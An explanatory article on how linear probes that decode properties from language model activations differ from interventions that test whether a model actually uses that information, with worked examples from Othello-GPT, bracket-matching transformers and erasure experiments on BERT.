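# Linear decodability versus causal use of information in language model activations

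## What a probe shows and what an intervention tests

A language model turns text into vectors of numbers. A linear classifier given only the vector for one word can often predict whether the word is a noun, or whether the statement it ends is true. A property that a classifier can recover in this way is *decodable*, but the model doesn't necessarily use it to produce its output. Researchers test whether it does by editing the vectors while the model runs and checking whether the output changes, and sometimes the output stays the same.

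### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. The model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each one. Each layer then updates every token's vector. After the last layer, a matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for each possible next token. A token's vector at a given layer is called an *activation*. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

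Layers update the vector by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling operation. The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron) is a small nonlinear network that works on each token separately.

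The running total is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that does no processing and is just the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads the stream through weight matrices, which can respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others. An attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Information can therefore remain available to a classifier through many layers even if no later component reads it.

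### Training and scoring a linear probe

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations, while the model itself stays fixed. The researcher runs the model over labelled examples, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, fits the probe to the saved vectors, and scores it on examples kept out of the fitting. For a property with several classes the probe is

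$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights per class, $b$ holds one offset per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training picks the $W$ and $b$ that minimise cross-entropy, a penalty for putting low probability on the right class. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

For a yes-or-no property, a probe needs only one weight vector $w$. It predicts yes when $w \cdot h + b$ is positive, so a plane divides activation space into a yes side and a no side. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to that plane, and $w$ scaled to length 1 is the probe's *direction*. For a numerical property, such as a year, $w \cdot h + b$ is itself the prediction.

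A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 80% of the words in a test set are nouns, a probe that scores 80% may have learned only to always answer "noun". A property is decodable when a probe can predict it on held-out data more accurately than guessing from label frequencies would.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool on image classifiers and compared it to a thermometer inserted at any layer. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point they measured. They asked only whether information about some factor was present at each layer. Researchers studying language developed the same method independently at about the same time, and they often read more into the scores. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021)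 cites some who took high accuracy as a sign of a good representation, others who took it as a sign that the information was readable or extractable, and some who held that a linear probe reveals the features the network actually uses. Alain and Bengio's own results gave a reason for caution. They probed a network for handwritten digits before it had been trained, when it had not learned to use any information, and found that its layers of random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

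*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how much of a probe's high accuracy comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from the activations of ELMo, a pre-transformer language model. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. They argue that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task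 as well as on the representation.

Such controls work best for properties of single words, as Belinkov points out, but researchers have adapted them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position in a chain of reasoning, to check that its probes detect more than the position. All 50 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B beat that control. A good control can rule out one simple explanation of a high score, but it cannot show that the model uses the information, because the probe is fitted after the model has been trained and the procedure never involves the model's own output.

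### What "used" means

A model *uses* information if changing that information in the activations, and nothing else, would change the model's output.

Information has to be present before a model can use it. Everything after layer $\ell$ is a function of the activations at layer $\ell$, so if the joint distribution of those activations across all tokens does not depend on a property, the distribution of the output does not depend on it either. But information can be present without being used, because a function can ignore part of its input. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing as one source of information that no later layer uses. They also note that a probe may pick up a correlate of its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech.

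Activations can contain information that is not *linearly* decodable. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, where chance is about 1%. Ordinary transformers do much of their reading through linear maps, and Saurez and colleagues argue that this is why linear probes work on them as well as they do, but a failed linear probe is still poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

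Philosophers of cognitive science have discussed a similar distinction for longer than machine learning researchers have. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from that literature for saying that a model's activations *represent* a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which Harding considers shown if a probe achieves low enough error on test data. Second, the model must use that information to perform its task. Third, an activation must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property by carrying the wrong value for a particular input.

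The last criterion is useful when a model makes mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, a transformer from 2018, has been fine-tuned to judge grammar and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". BERT may have mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, a researcher would edit the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability. If it does not, the explanation fails for that activation.

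Harding's test of use sets strict requirements for the edit. The edit must make every plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows which way of decoding the property the later layers rely on. It must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. The information counts as used if the model then performs worse on the task, which is a slightly narrower condition than any change in output.

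It is hard to edit one property of an activation and leave everything else unchanged. Take the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave". Suppose an edit removes the distinction between singular and plural from the activation, and BERT's preference disappears. This doesn't prove that BERT used the distinction, because the same edit may have garbled what the activation carried about the structure of the sentence, and that could have removed the preference. An experiment can also miss a real effect when a back-up mechanism in a later layer makes up for the lost information. Harding accepts that no experiment can control for every other property, and suggests checking many of them and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size.

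### Four ways to edit an activation

An *intervention* changes an activation partway through the computation and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Most experiments that test whether a model uses a piece of information rely on one of four kinds of intervention.

*Erasing* a property means removing from the activation whatever a probe reads. If the probe reads a single direction $w$ of length 1, erasure changes the activation $h$ to $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, and the probe then gives the same answer for every input. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) measures a model's use of a property by erasing it and recording how the model's behaviour changes.

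*Flipping* a property means moving the activation across the probe's separating plane so that the probe outputs the opposite value. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) does this to make the probe classify a word outside a relative clause as inside one.

*Shifting* an activation $h$ along a direction $v$ means adding a fixed multiple of $v$ to get $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the average activations of two classes.

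In a *swap*, researchers run the model on another input where the property has a different value, then copy the activation from that run into the original run. In *subspace patching*, they copy only the activation's component in a chosen subspace.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores leading methods for making these edits on how fully they change the target property and how little they disturb others, and finds a tradeoff between the two in every method. Edits that replace the property's value with a different one did better overall than edits that remove it.

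### An example with three coordinates

A model small enough to check by hand shows the difference between decoding and use. Let a label $z$ be either +1 or −1, and let the activation be $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$, with $h_1 = h_2 = z$ and $h_3$ pure noise. The output is $3h_1$. A probe with weights $(0, 1, 0)$ reads $h_2$ and predicts $z$ perfectly, even though the model doesn't use $h_2$ to compute its output.

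| Edit | Activation when $z = +1$ | Output | Can a new probe decode $z$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1, 1, h_3)$ | 3 | Yes, from $h_1$ or $h_2$ |
| Set $h_2$ to zero | $(1, 0, h_3)$ | 3 | Yes, from $h_1$ |
| Flip the sign of $h_2$ | $(1, -1, h_3)$ | 3 | Yes, from $h_1$ or $h_2$ |
| Set $h_1$ to zero | $(0, 1, h_3)$ | 0 | Yes, from $h_2$ |
| Flip the sign of $h_1$ | $(-1, 1, h_3)$ | −3 | Yes, from $h_1$ or $h_2$ |
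| Set both to zero | $(0, 0, h_3)$ | 0 | No |

Changing $h_2$ does not affect the output. The probe is perfectly accurate, but its direction is *inert*, meaning that edits along it leave the output unchanged. Even perfect probe accuracy therefore cannot establish that the model uses the information.

Setting $h_1$ to zero removes the output's dependence on $z$, but $z$ remains perfectly decodable from $h_2$. Decoding $z$ with a new probe after this edit therefore doesn't show that the edit failed. Zeroing $h_2$ instead leaves the output unchanged, but this doesn't show that the model ignores $z$, because the output still depends completely on $z$ through $h_1$. A claim that a model uses some information has to specify where in the activations that information sits, since real models also hold redundant copies.

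More data would not help the probe identify the right coordinate. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ agree on every input, the weights $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(½, ½, 0)$ all give identical predictions, and a typical fitting procedure would return the even split. Erasing that direction sets both coordinates to zero, which also sets the output to zero. This correctly shows that the model uses $z$, but attributes half the effect to $h_2$.

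Only an edit that changes one coordinate without the other can distinguish their effects, and such an edit creates an activation like $(1, 0, h_3)$, which no input produces. This is harmless here because the output formula is simple. In a real network the later layers are nonlinear, and Harding warns that pushing an activation far from its usual values can cause strange behaviour, especially when many layers follow.

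Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split in Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of many learned features, few of them active at once, to break down the direction of a probe for whether statements are true. Of the 16 features best aligned with the probe, only 2 were among the 16 that most affected the model's answer by a gradient measure. When the model was told to answer deceptively, removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of its true-or-false answers, while removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6% and removing random features flipped 1%.

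The order of those numbers is unsurprising, since the gradient measure selects features likely to change the answer. Some of the gap also comes from ranking the probe's features by alignment alone. When the selection also accounted for how active the features were, removing the chosen ones flipped 17.6% of answers.

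## Models trained on tasks whose needs are known

Nobody can list everything a model like Gemma needs to predict text, so a property that looks unused on one set of prompts may matter on another. A small network trained on a single, well-understood task avoids this problem, because the researcher knows in advance whether the task requires a property and can compare that with what a probe can decode.

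### Sentence encoders with no reason to track tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a property useless to a network and then tested whether a probe could still decode it. The network's task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used encoders that turn each sentence into one vector and a small classifier that compares the two vectors. They trained on MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs.

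To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense is then the same in every example, so it cannot help distinguish the answers. They built one similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on ordinary MultiNLI samples of equal size, where the property varies.

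They then trained a small nonlinear probe on each encoder's sentence vectors, using separate sentences in which the property does vary. The words that reveal the property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe could not score well by memorising words, which is the problem that control tasks measure.

The table shows probe accuracy for one of the four encoders, a bidirectional LSTM. This older kind of network reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and the sentence vector here is the average of the vectors it produces for each word. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

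| Property | Starting word vectors | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Tense | Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | Random | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. The largest drop across all four encoders with pretrained word vectors was 2.6 points. The encoder trained only on past-tense pairs also performed well on its main task, scoring 65.1% on past-tense test pairs against 63.5% for the comparison encoder.

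Much of the decodable information came from the word vectors. The encoders started with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned earlier from a large body of text, and inference training then adjusted them. When Ravichander and colleagues instead started with random vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe on an encoder with pretrained vectors therefore measures the combined results of two training tasks, and a high score gives little evidence of which task made the property decodable.

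Word vectors don't fully explain the probes' accuracy, though. In the lower half of the table, the probes still do better than chance, and their accuracy again barely depends on whether the property varied in training.

The control is imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues sorted sentences with an automatic parser, and the resulting labels matched the probing dataset's labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense set. Holding a property constant also creates no training pressure for the encoder to discard it.

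### A random letter that stays readable

Ravichander and colleagues' second experiment fixes both problems. Each "sentence" is a string of up to 30 letters, all *a* or *b*, and the first string implies the second if both begin with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a *c* at a random place after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The presence of a *c* varies from string to string and has nothing to do with the answer.

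An LSTM encoder learned the task perfectly, and a probe on its vectors predicted with 90.3% accuracy whether a string contained a *c*. The task doesn't require this information. The encoder also answered every test pair correctly, with and without a *c*, so its answers on those strings did not depend on the letter.

Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding. They varied the encoder's size from 10 to 600 units and found that smaller encoders did the task equally well but held less decodable information about the *c*, so spare capacity seems to be part of the cause. The training objective is consistent with this, since it penalises wrong answers and storing the *c* doesn't cause any.

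Even adversarial training failed to remove information about the *c* from the encoders' vectors. During training, a classifier tried to detect the *c* while the encoder learned to defeat it. This classifier ended up no better than guessing, but a new one trained afterwards on the same vectors detected the *c* at least 94.5% of the time.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, finding the legal moves requires the variable that the probe reads, which is the state of the board. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is. A list of past moves does not show the board directly, because a disc can change colour many times.

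Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the square on which a player put a disc, and the training data contained neither the rules nor any picture of the board. The trained model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the game tree.

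Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe reduced the error rate to 1.7%. They concluded that the model stores the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, while the best linear probe for black and white reached 75.0%.

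A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For a square with a disc on it, let $r = +1$ if the disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t = +1$ if black is to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc is black exactly when $rt = +1$. Suppose the activation holds $r$ and $t$ as two separate coordinates. A linear probe for black computes $ar + bt + k$, which has to be positive when $r$ and $t$ agree and negative when they differ:

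$$a + b + k > 0, \quad -a - b + k > 0, \quad a - b + k < 0, \quad -a + b + k < 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $k > 0$, and adding the last two gives $k < 0$, so no linear probe can do it. A nonlinear probe can succeed by multiplying $r$ by $t$. The mine-and-yours code also suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the model can apply one procedure on every turn.

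The linear probe's 75% accuracy on black, white and empty is weak evidence that the model tracks the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on summaries of the move list that record who placed each disc but ignore every colour change, and these reached 80% on the same labels. On mine, yours and empty, classifiers trained on the same summaries reached 81%, while the linear probe on the model's activations reached 99%. Only the mine-and-yours result shows that the model has kept track of the discs that changed colour.

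### Editing the board

To test whether the model consults this board when it picks a move, Li and colleagues took an unfinished game, chose one disc, and edited the activation at the last token until their nonlinear probe reported the other colour. They did this by gradient descent on the activation itself,

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x},$$

where $L$ is the probe's cross-entropy loss measured against the altered board. If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, the edited model's $N$ highest-scoring moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted every illegal move in that set and every legal move missing from it.

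Over 1,000 test cases scored against the altered board, the unedited model averaged 2.68 errors per case and the edited model averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they used the "empty" direction to remove a disc. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats this kind of edit in models trained on several variants of the game. A probe fitted to one variant worked almost as well for editing the boards of a second variant as the second variant's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

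The edits made the model choose moves that were legal on a board the researcher had specified, even when that board was unlike any in its training. This is stronger evidence of causal use than a fall in accuracy would be, because merely damaging the model could also lower its accuracy but would not make it choose moves that fit a particular board.

Editing one layer is often not enough to change the model's predictions. In one example from Li and colleagues, the probe decoded the original colour again one layer after the edit. Attention can bring in information from earlier tokens, which the edit doesn't change, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at each later layer. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed.

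At a single layer and token, however, OthelloGPT seems to have no second linear copy of the board state. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to read the state of each square after the sixth of the model's eight layers (layer 5 in their numbering), and it scored 99.4%. When they removed the two directions the probe used for each square and trained a new probe on the rest, it scored 33%, no better than guessing among three answers.

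Singh and colleagues also found some neurons in the later MLP layers that fire when a particular line of discs makes a move on a particular square legal. For squares outside the central 4×4, switching off the neurons for one line cut the move's probability by more than 90% in 34% of the positions where that line made the move legal. Where a different line made the same move legal, the probability fell by that much in 8% of positions.

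The model's board representation doesn't account for all of its play. Nanda and colleagues found many positions, from about the middle of a game onward, where the model predicted every legal move correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probe first read the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler rules can be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use the board alongside any shortcuts it has.

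### Brackets: three variables and one attention link

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses a task with several easily defined variables, only one of which determines the answer. The model reads strings such as `([{}])`, in which every bracket must close in the right order. The *depth* at any point is the number of brackets still open, and the *top of the stack* is the most recent of these. The *distance* between two brackets is the number of steps between them in the tree that the nesting forms. A model needs only the top of the stack to choose the right closing bracket.

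Sharma and colleagues' basic models had two layers with one attention head each and activations of 16 to 64 dimensions. They were trained on sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models reached 98.2% to 100% *long-distance accuracy*, the share of closing brackets they got right among pairs at least 10 positions apart. On four harder versions of the task, with more bracket types, deeper nesting or both, the models scored above 99.8%.

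Probes on the activations after the second layer gave uneven results. A linear probe identified the top of the stack perfectly. A probe for depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67 and explained 44% of its variance, rising to between 71% and 89% in the harder versions. The distance probe's predictions correlated with the true distance at 0.35, but its squared error was larger than that from always predicting the average. Sharma and colleagues count all three variables as decodable, though the evidence for distance is weak.

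The top of the stack also shows up in the attention pattern. When the model has to close a bracket, the second layer's head puts at least 98% of its weight on the matching opener, compared with about 1.3% if the weight were spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues masked this link by setting its attention score to minus infinity, which made its weight zero. In the harder versions, long-distance accuracy fell by 96.7 points. Masking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points.

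Removing what the probes read from the residual stream did far less. Removing depth had no effect on long-distance accuracy in the harder versions. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed progressively larger subspaces aligned with the probe and compared them with random subspaces of the same size, in a model with 64 dimensions:

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance probe's subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
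|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 points | 30.1 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

Removing up to eight of the probe's dimensions does less harm than removing the same number of random ones, so the edit's failure can't be explained by the model being robust to every change of that size. At 16 dimensions, the edit removes a quarter of the activation, so the damage is no longer much evidence about distance in particular.

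### What the bracket ablations could have missed

Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe's direction for the top of the stack from the residual stream, and accuracy fell much less than when they masked the attention link. They take this as a sign that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But the model computes its prediction from the residual stream after the last layer, so the type of bracket to close must be represented there, and the prediction must depend on it. If accuracy stays high after the probe's direction is removed there, enough of that information must remain. This would not be surprising, since one direction can hardly encode a choice among 20 types.

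Depth and distance could also have survived ablation along other directions. Singh and colleagues trained a new probe after their ablation to check that nothing readable remained, but Sharma and colleagues report no such check. The doubt is greater for distance, because its probe predicts so poorly that it may have missed most of the information.

Another weakness is that the probes read the residual stream after the final layer, when attention has already retrieved the matching bracket. Editing the stream there cannot affect that retrieval, even if the second layer's attention used depth or distance to find the bracket.

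One of their own tests suggests that the model did use something like the decodable depth and distance. Attention compares a *query* vector computed at one token with a *key* vector computed at another. Sharma and colleagues translated the probe's directions into query and key space and removed them there. The attention weight on the matching bracket dropped by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably does use the decodable geometry, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that depth and distance go unused. The result is hard to interpret because they compare it with the weak effects in the residual stream, not with the effect of removing random directions in query and key space. Random removals did considerable damage elsewhere in the same model.

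The measure of success is also narrow, since long-distance accuracy measures only whether the model closes the right type of bracket. Depth matters for other predictions, because no bracket can close at depth zero and the next bracket must be a closing one at the maximum depth. An edit to depth might change those predictions while leaving long-distance accuracy at 100%.

The ablations support only the narrower claim that the directions these probes found after the last layer contribute little to choosing the closing bracket. The attention result is firmer, although it too depends on the individual model. One model trained with a different random seed did the matching in the first layer instead of the second. In a follow-up on subject–verb agreement in simple template sentences, masking the second-layer link from verb to subject reduced three of four models to chance accuracy. The fourth carried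 part of the information through the first layer and failed only when Sharma and colleagues masked both links.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports even more variety. Its two-layer transformers all scored at least 97% on a smaller bracket task, yet most of their attention patterns did not pick out the top of the stack. Researchers therefore cannot infer which mechanism a given model has learned just from knowing what the task needs.

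### When the decoded variable is used

Probe accuracy does not distinguish the variables a model uses from those it doesn't. Probes recovered the irrelevant letter *c* 90% of the time, more reliably than they recovered tense in encoders that could have used tense. The first difference between used and unused variables is whether the correct answer depends on them. Othello's legal moves depend on who owns each disc, but the answer to the inference task never depends on the *c*, and the type of a closing bracket doesn't depend on depth once the top of the stack is known.

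The same variable can matter in one task but not in another. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* reports an experiment on strings that a program can check by keeping counts. A linear probe read the stack depth from the model's activations, and removing the probe's main direction reduced accuracy on whole sequences to nearly zero. This is the opposite of the result for depth in the bracket models, although the random removals in that study show why such a drop needs to be compared with the effect of removing other directions.

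The second difference is the variable's position in the network. Even a variable that the task needs has no effect at a point where no later component reads it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, showed this in models trained on Othello. They edited the board representation at one layer at a time, so that the probe decoded the board that a different last move would have produced, and checked whether the model's next-move scores became closer to its scores for that board. In an eight-layer model, the edits worked best in the middle layers. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probe's accuracy there was 99.5%, at or near its peak. Li and colleagues suggest that this is likely because too little computation remains that late in the network to turn a changed board into changed moves.

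Hazineh and colleagues also trained a single-layer model, which played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe decoded the board from it about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer model (90.8%), but editing the board in the one-layer model did not produce the expected change in its moves. A four-layer model with one attention head per layer did respond to edits, much as the eight-layer model did.

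Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks encode the board without using it, but the one-layer result may have more to do with where they edited the activations. They edited after the model's only layer, where just the output matrix remains, and a linear map cannot compute whether a line of opposing discs ends in one of the player's own. The layer's MLP could compute part of this, but it runs before the edit. Editing between the attention and the MLP would test whether the one-layer model uses the board at all.

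## Part of speech in BERT, erased by repeated projection

BERT learned by filling in missing words. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether that requires information about part of speech, such as the fact that "ran" is a verb. They erased this information from BERT's activations and counted how many more words the model got wrong, then did the same for five other linguistic properties.

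### Iterative nullspace projection

The erasure method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, came from a project on bias. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to strip gender from text representations so that a classifier trained on them could not rely on it. INLP starts from activations with known labels and works like this:

1. Train a linear probe, with weight matrix $W$, to predict the property.
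2. Project every activation onto the *nullspace* of $W$, the set of vectors $x$ for which $Wx = 0$.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations. If it still does better than always guessing the commonest label, return to step 2 with the new weights.

When the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, the projection matrix is

$$P = I - W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W.$$

Multiplying out gives $WP = 0$, so the old classifier produces the same scores for every input. Each new classifier is trained only on projected data, so its directions are at right angles to the earlier ones. The projections combine into one matrix, which a researcher can apply to any activation without changing BERT's weights. Elazar and colleagues stopped training new classifiers when the latest one came within one percentage point of the majority rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

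A two-dimensional example shows why one projection may not be enough. Let $s$ and $n$ be independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, let the label be the sign of $s$, and let the activation be $(s + n,\ n)$. The best linear classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers $s$ and gives perfect accuracy. Projecting out its direction, $(1, -1)$, turns the activation into

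$$\left(n + \tfrac{s}{2},\ \ n + \tfrac{s}{2}\right).$$

Some of $s$ remains, and a second classifier predicts the label correctly about 65% of the time. A second projection removes that too, but only by reducing the activation to $(0, 0)$.

Replacing $(s + n,\ n)$ with $(0,\ n)$ is a better edit because it erases $s$ in one step and preserves $n$, whereas INLP destroys both. Suppose the next layer reads only the second coordinate. It does not use $s$, yet its input drops to zero after the second projection, so anyone looking only at the damage would conclude that the model had relied on $s$. Even the first projection causes trouble, because it changes the second coordinate from $n$ to $n + s/2$, adding $s$ where it was absent.

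Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that INLP with least-squares classifiers takes one round to erase the label from activations of the form $(s + an,\ n)$ when $a = 0$ and two rounds for any other $a$, although a single number determines the label in every case. The number of directions INLP removes is therefore a poor guide to how many dimensions a property occupies.

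INLP also removes only the information that a linear classifier can detect. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

### The experiment and its two controls

Elazar and colleagues used the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 dimensions. Their six properties were:

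- coarse part of speech, with 12 tags such as noun and verb
- fine part of speech, with 45 tags that make distinctions such as singular and plural nouns
- the dependency label, which gives a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object
- the named-entity label, which marks names of people, places and so on
- whether a phrase starts at the word
- whether a phrase ends at the word.

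The main experiment erased each property after the last layer, and BERT then predicted the word at each position from the edited activation. The input was ordinary text with no words masked, so it included the words BERT had to predict. Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

Accuracy can fall after an erasure just because the edit removed a lot of the activation. To check for this, the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions. If the random edit lowered accuracy as much as the erasure did, they did not count the drop as evidence of use.

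Their other control gives the erased label back. They attached to each edited activation a 32-dimensional vector that stood for the word's true label, then trained the word-prediction layer to use it while keeping the rest of BERT fixed. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the loss. If it doesn't, the erasure must have taken something else as well. (They call this control selectivity, but it has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.)

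Recovery is weaker evidence than failure to recover, because the extra training lets the word layer adapt to the damaged activations, and because supplying the true label raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased. Full recovery therefore means an accuracy of roughly 97% or 98%, not 94%.

### What erasure did to word prediction

The last three columns of the table give BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each edit. Before any edit, accuracy was 94.12% for the first three properties and 94.00% for the others, which used a different set of texts.

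| Property | Majority rate | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Property erased | Random directions removed | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.44% | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 13.22% | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.76% | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Named entity | 86.09% | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
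| Phrase start | 59.25% | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| Phrase end | 58.51% | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5, and giving the label back restored accuracy completely. Named entities show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Fine part of speech has the largest gap between erasure and control, 44 points, but removing random directions alone lowered accuracy by 38 points, and giving the label back left accuracy about 5 points below its original level.

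The experiment shows very little about dependency labels. INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, which could leave as few as 30 dimensions. A model that loses nearly all of its last activation will fail regardless of what the lost part contained, and removing random directions did reduce accuracy to 12.31%. Erasure reduced accuracy only 5 points further, and both models were already performing very poorly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far BERT's whole probability distribution over words moved, was also similar, at 8.53 for erasure and 8.11 for random removal. Restoring the labels still left accuracy more than 20 points below its original level.

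Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the dependency erasure must have removed unrelated features, and suggest that this was partly because of the erasure's size. They still list dependency information among the things that matter for word prediction. It may well matter, but this result can't establish that. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more harm than the erasure.

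The erasure may have removed fewer than 738 dimensions, because that figure is the number of rounds times the number of labels (18 × 41), and some of the directions may overlap. Random directions almost never overlap, so the control may have removed more dimensions than the erasure. The gap for coarse part of speech would then be an underestimate.

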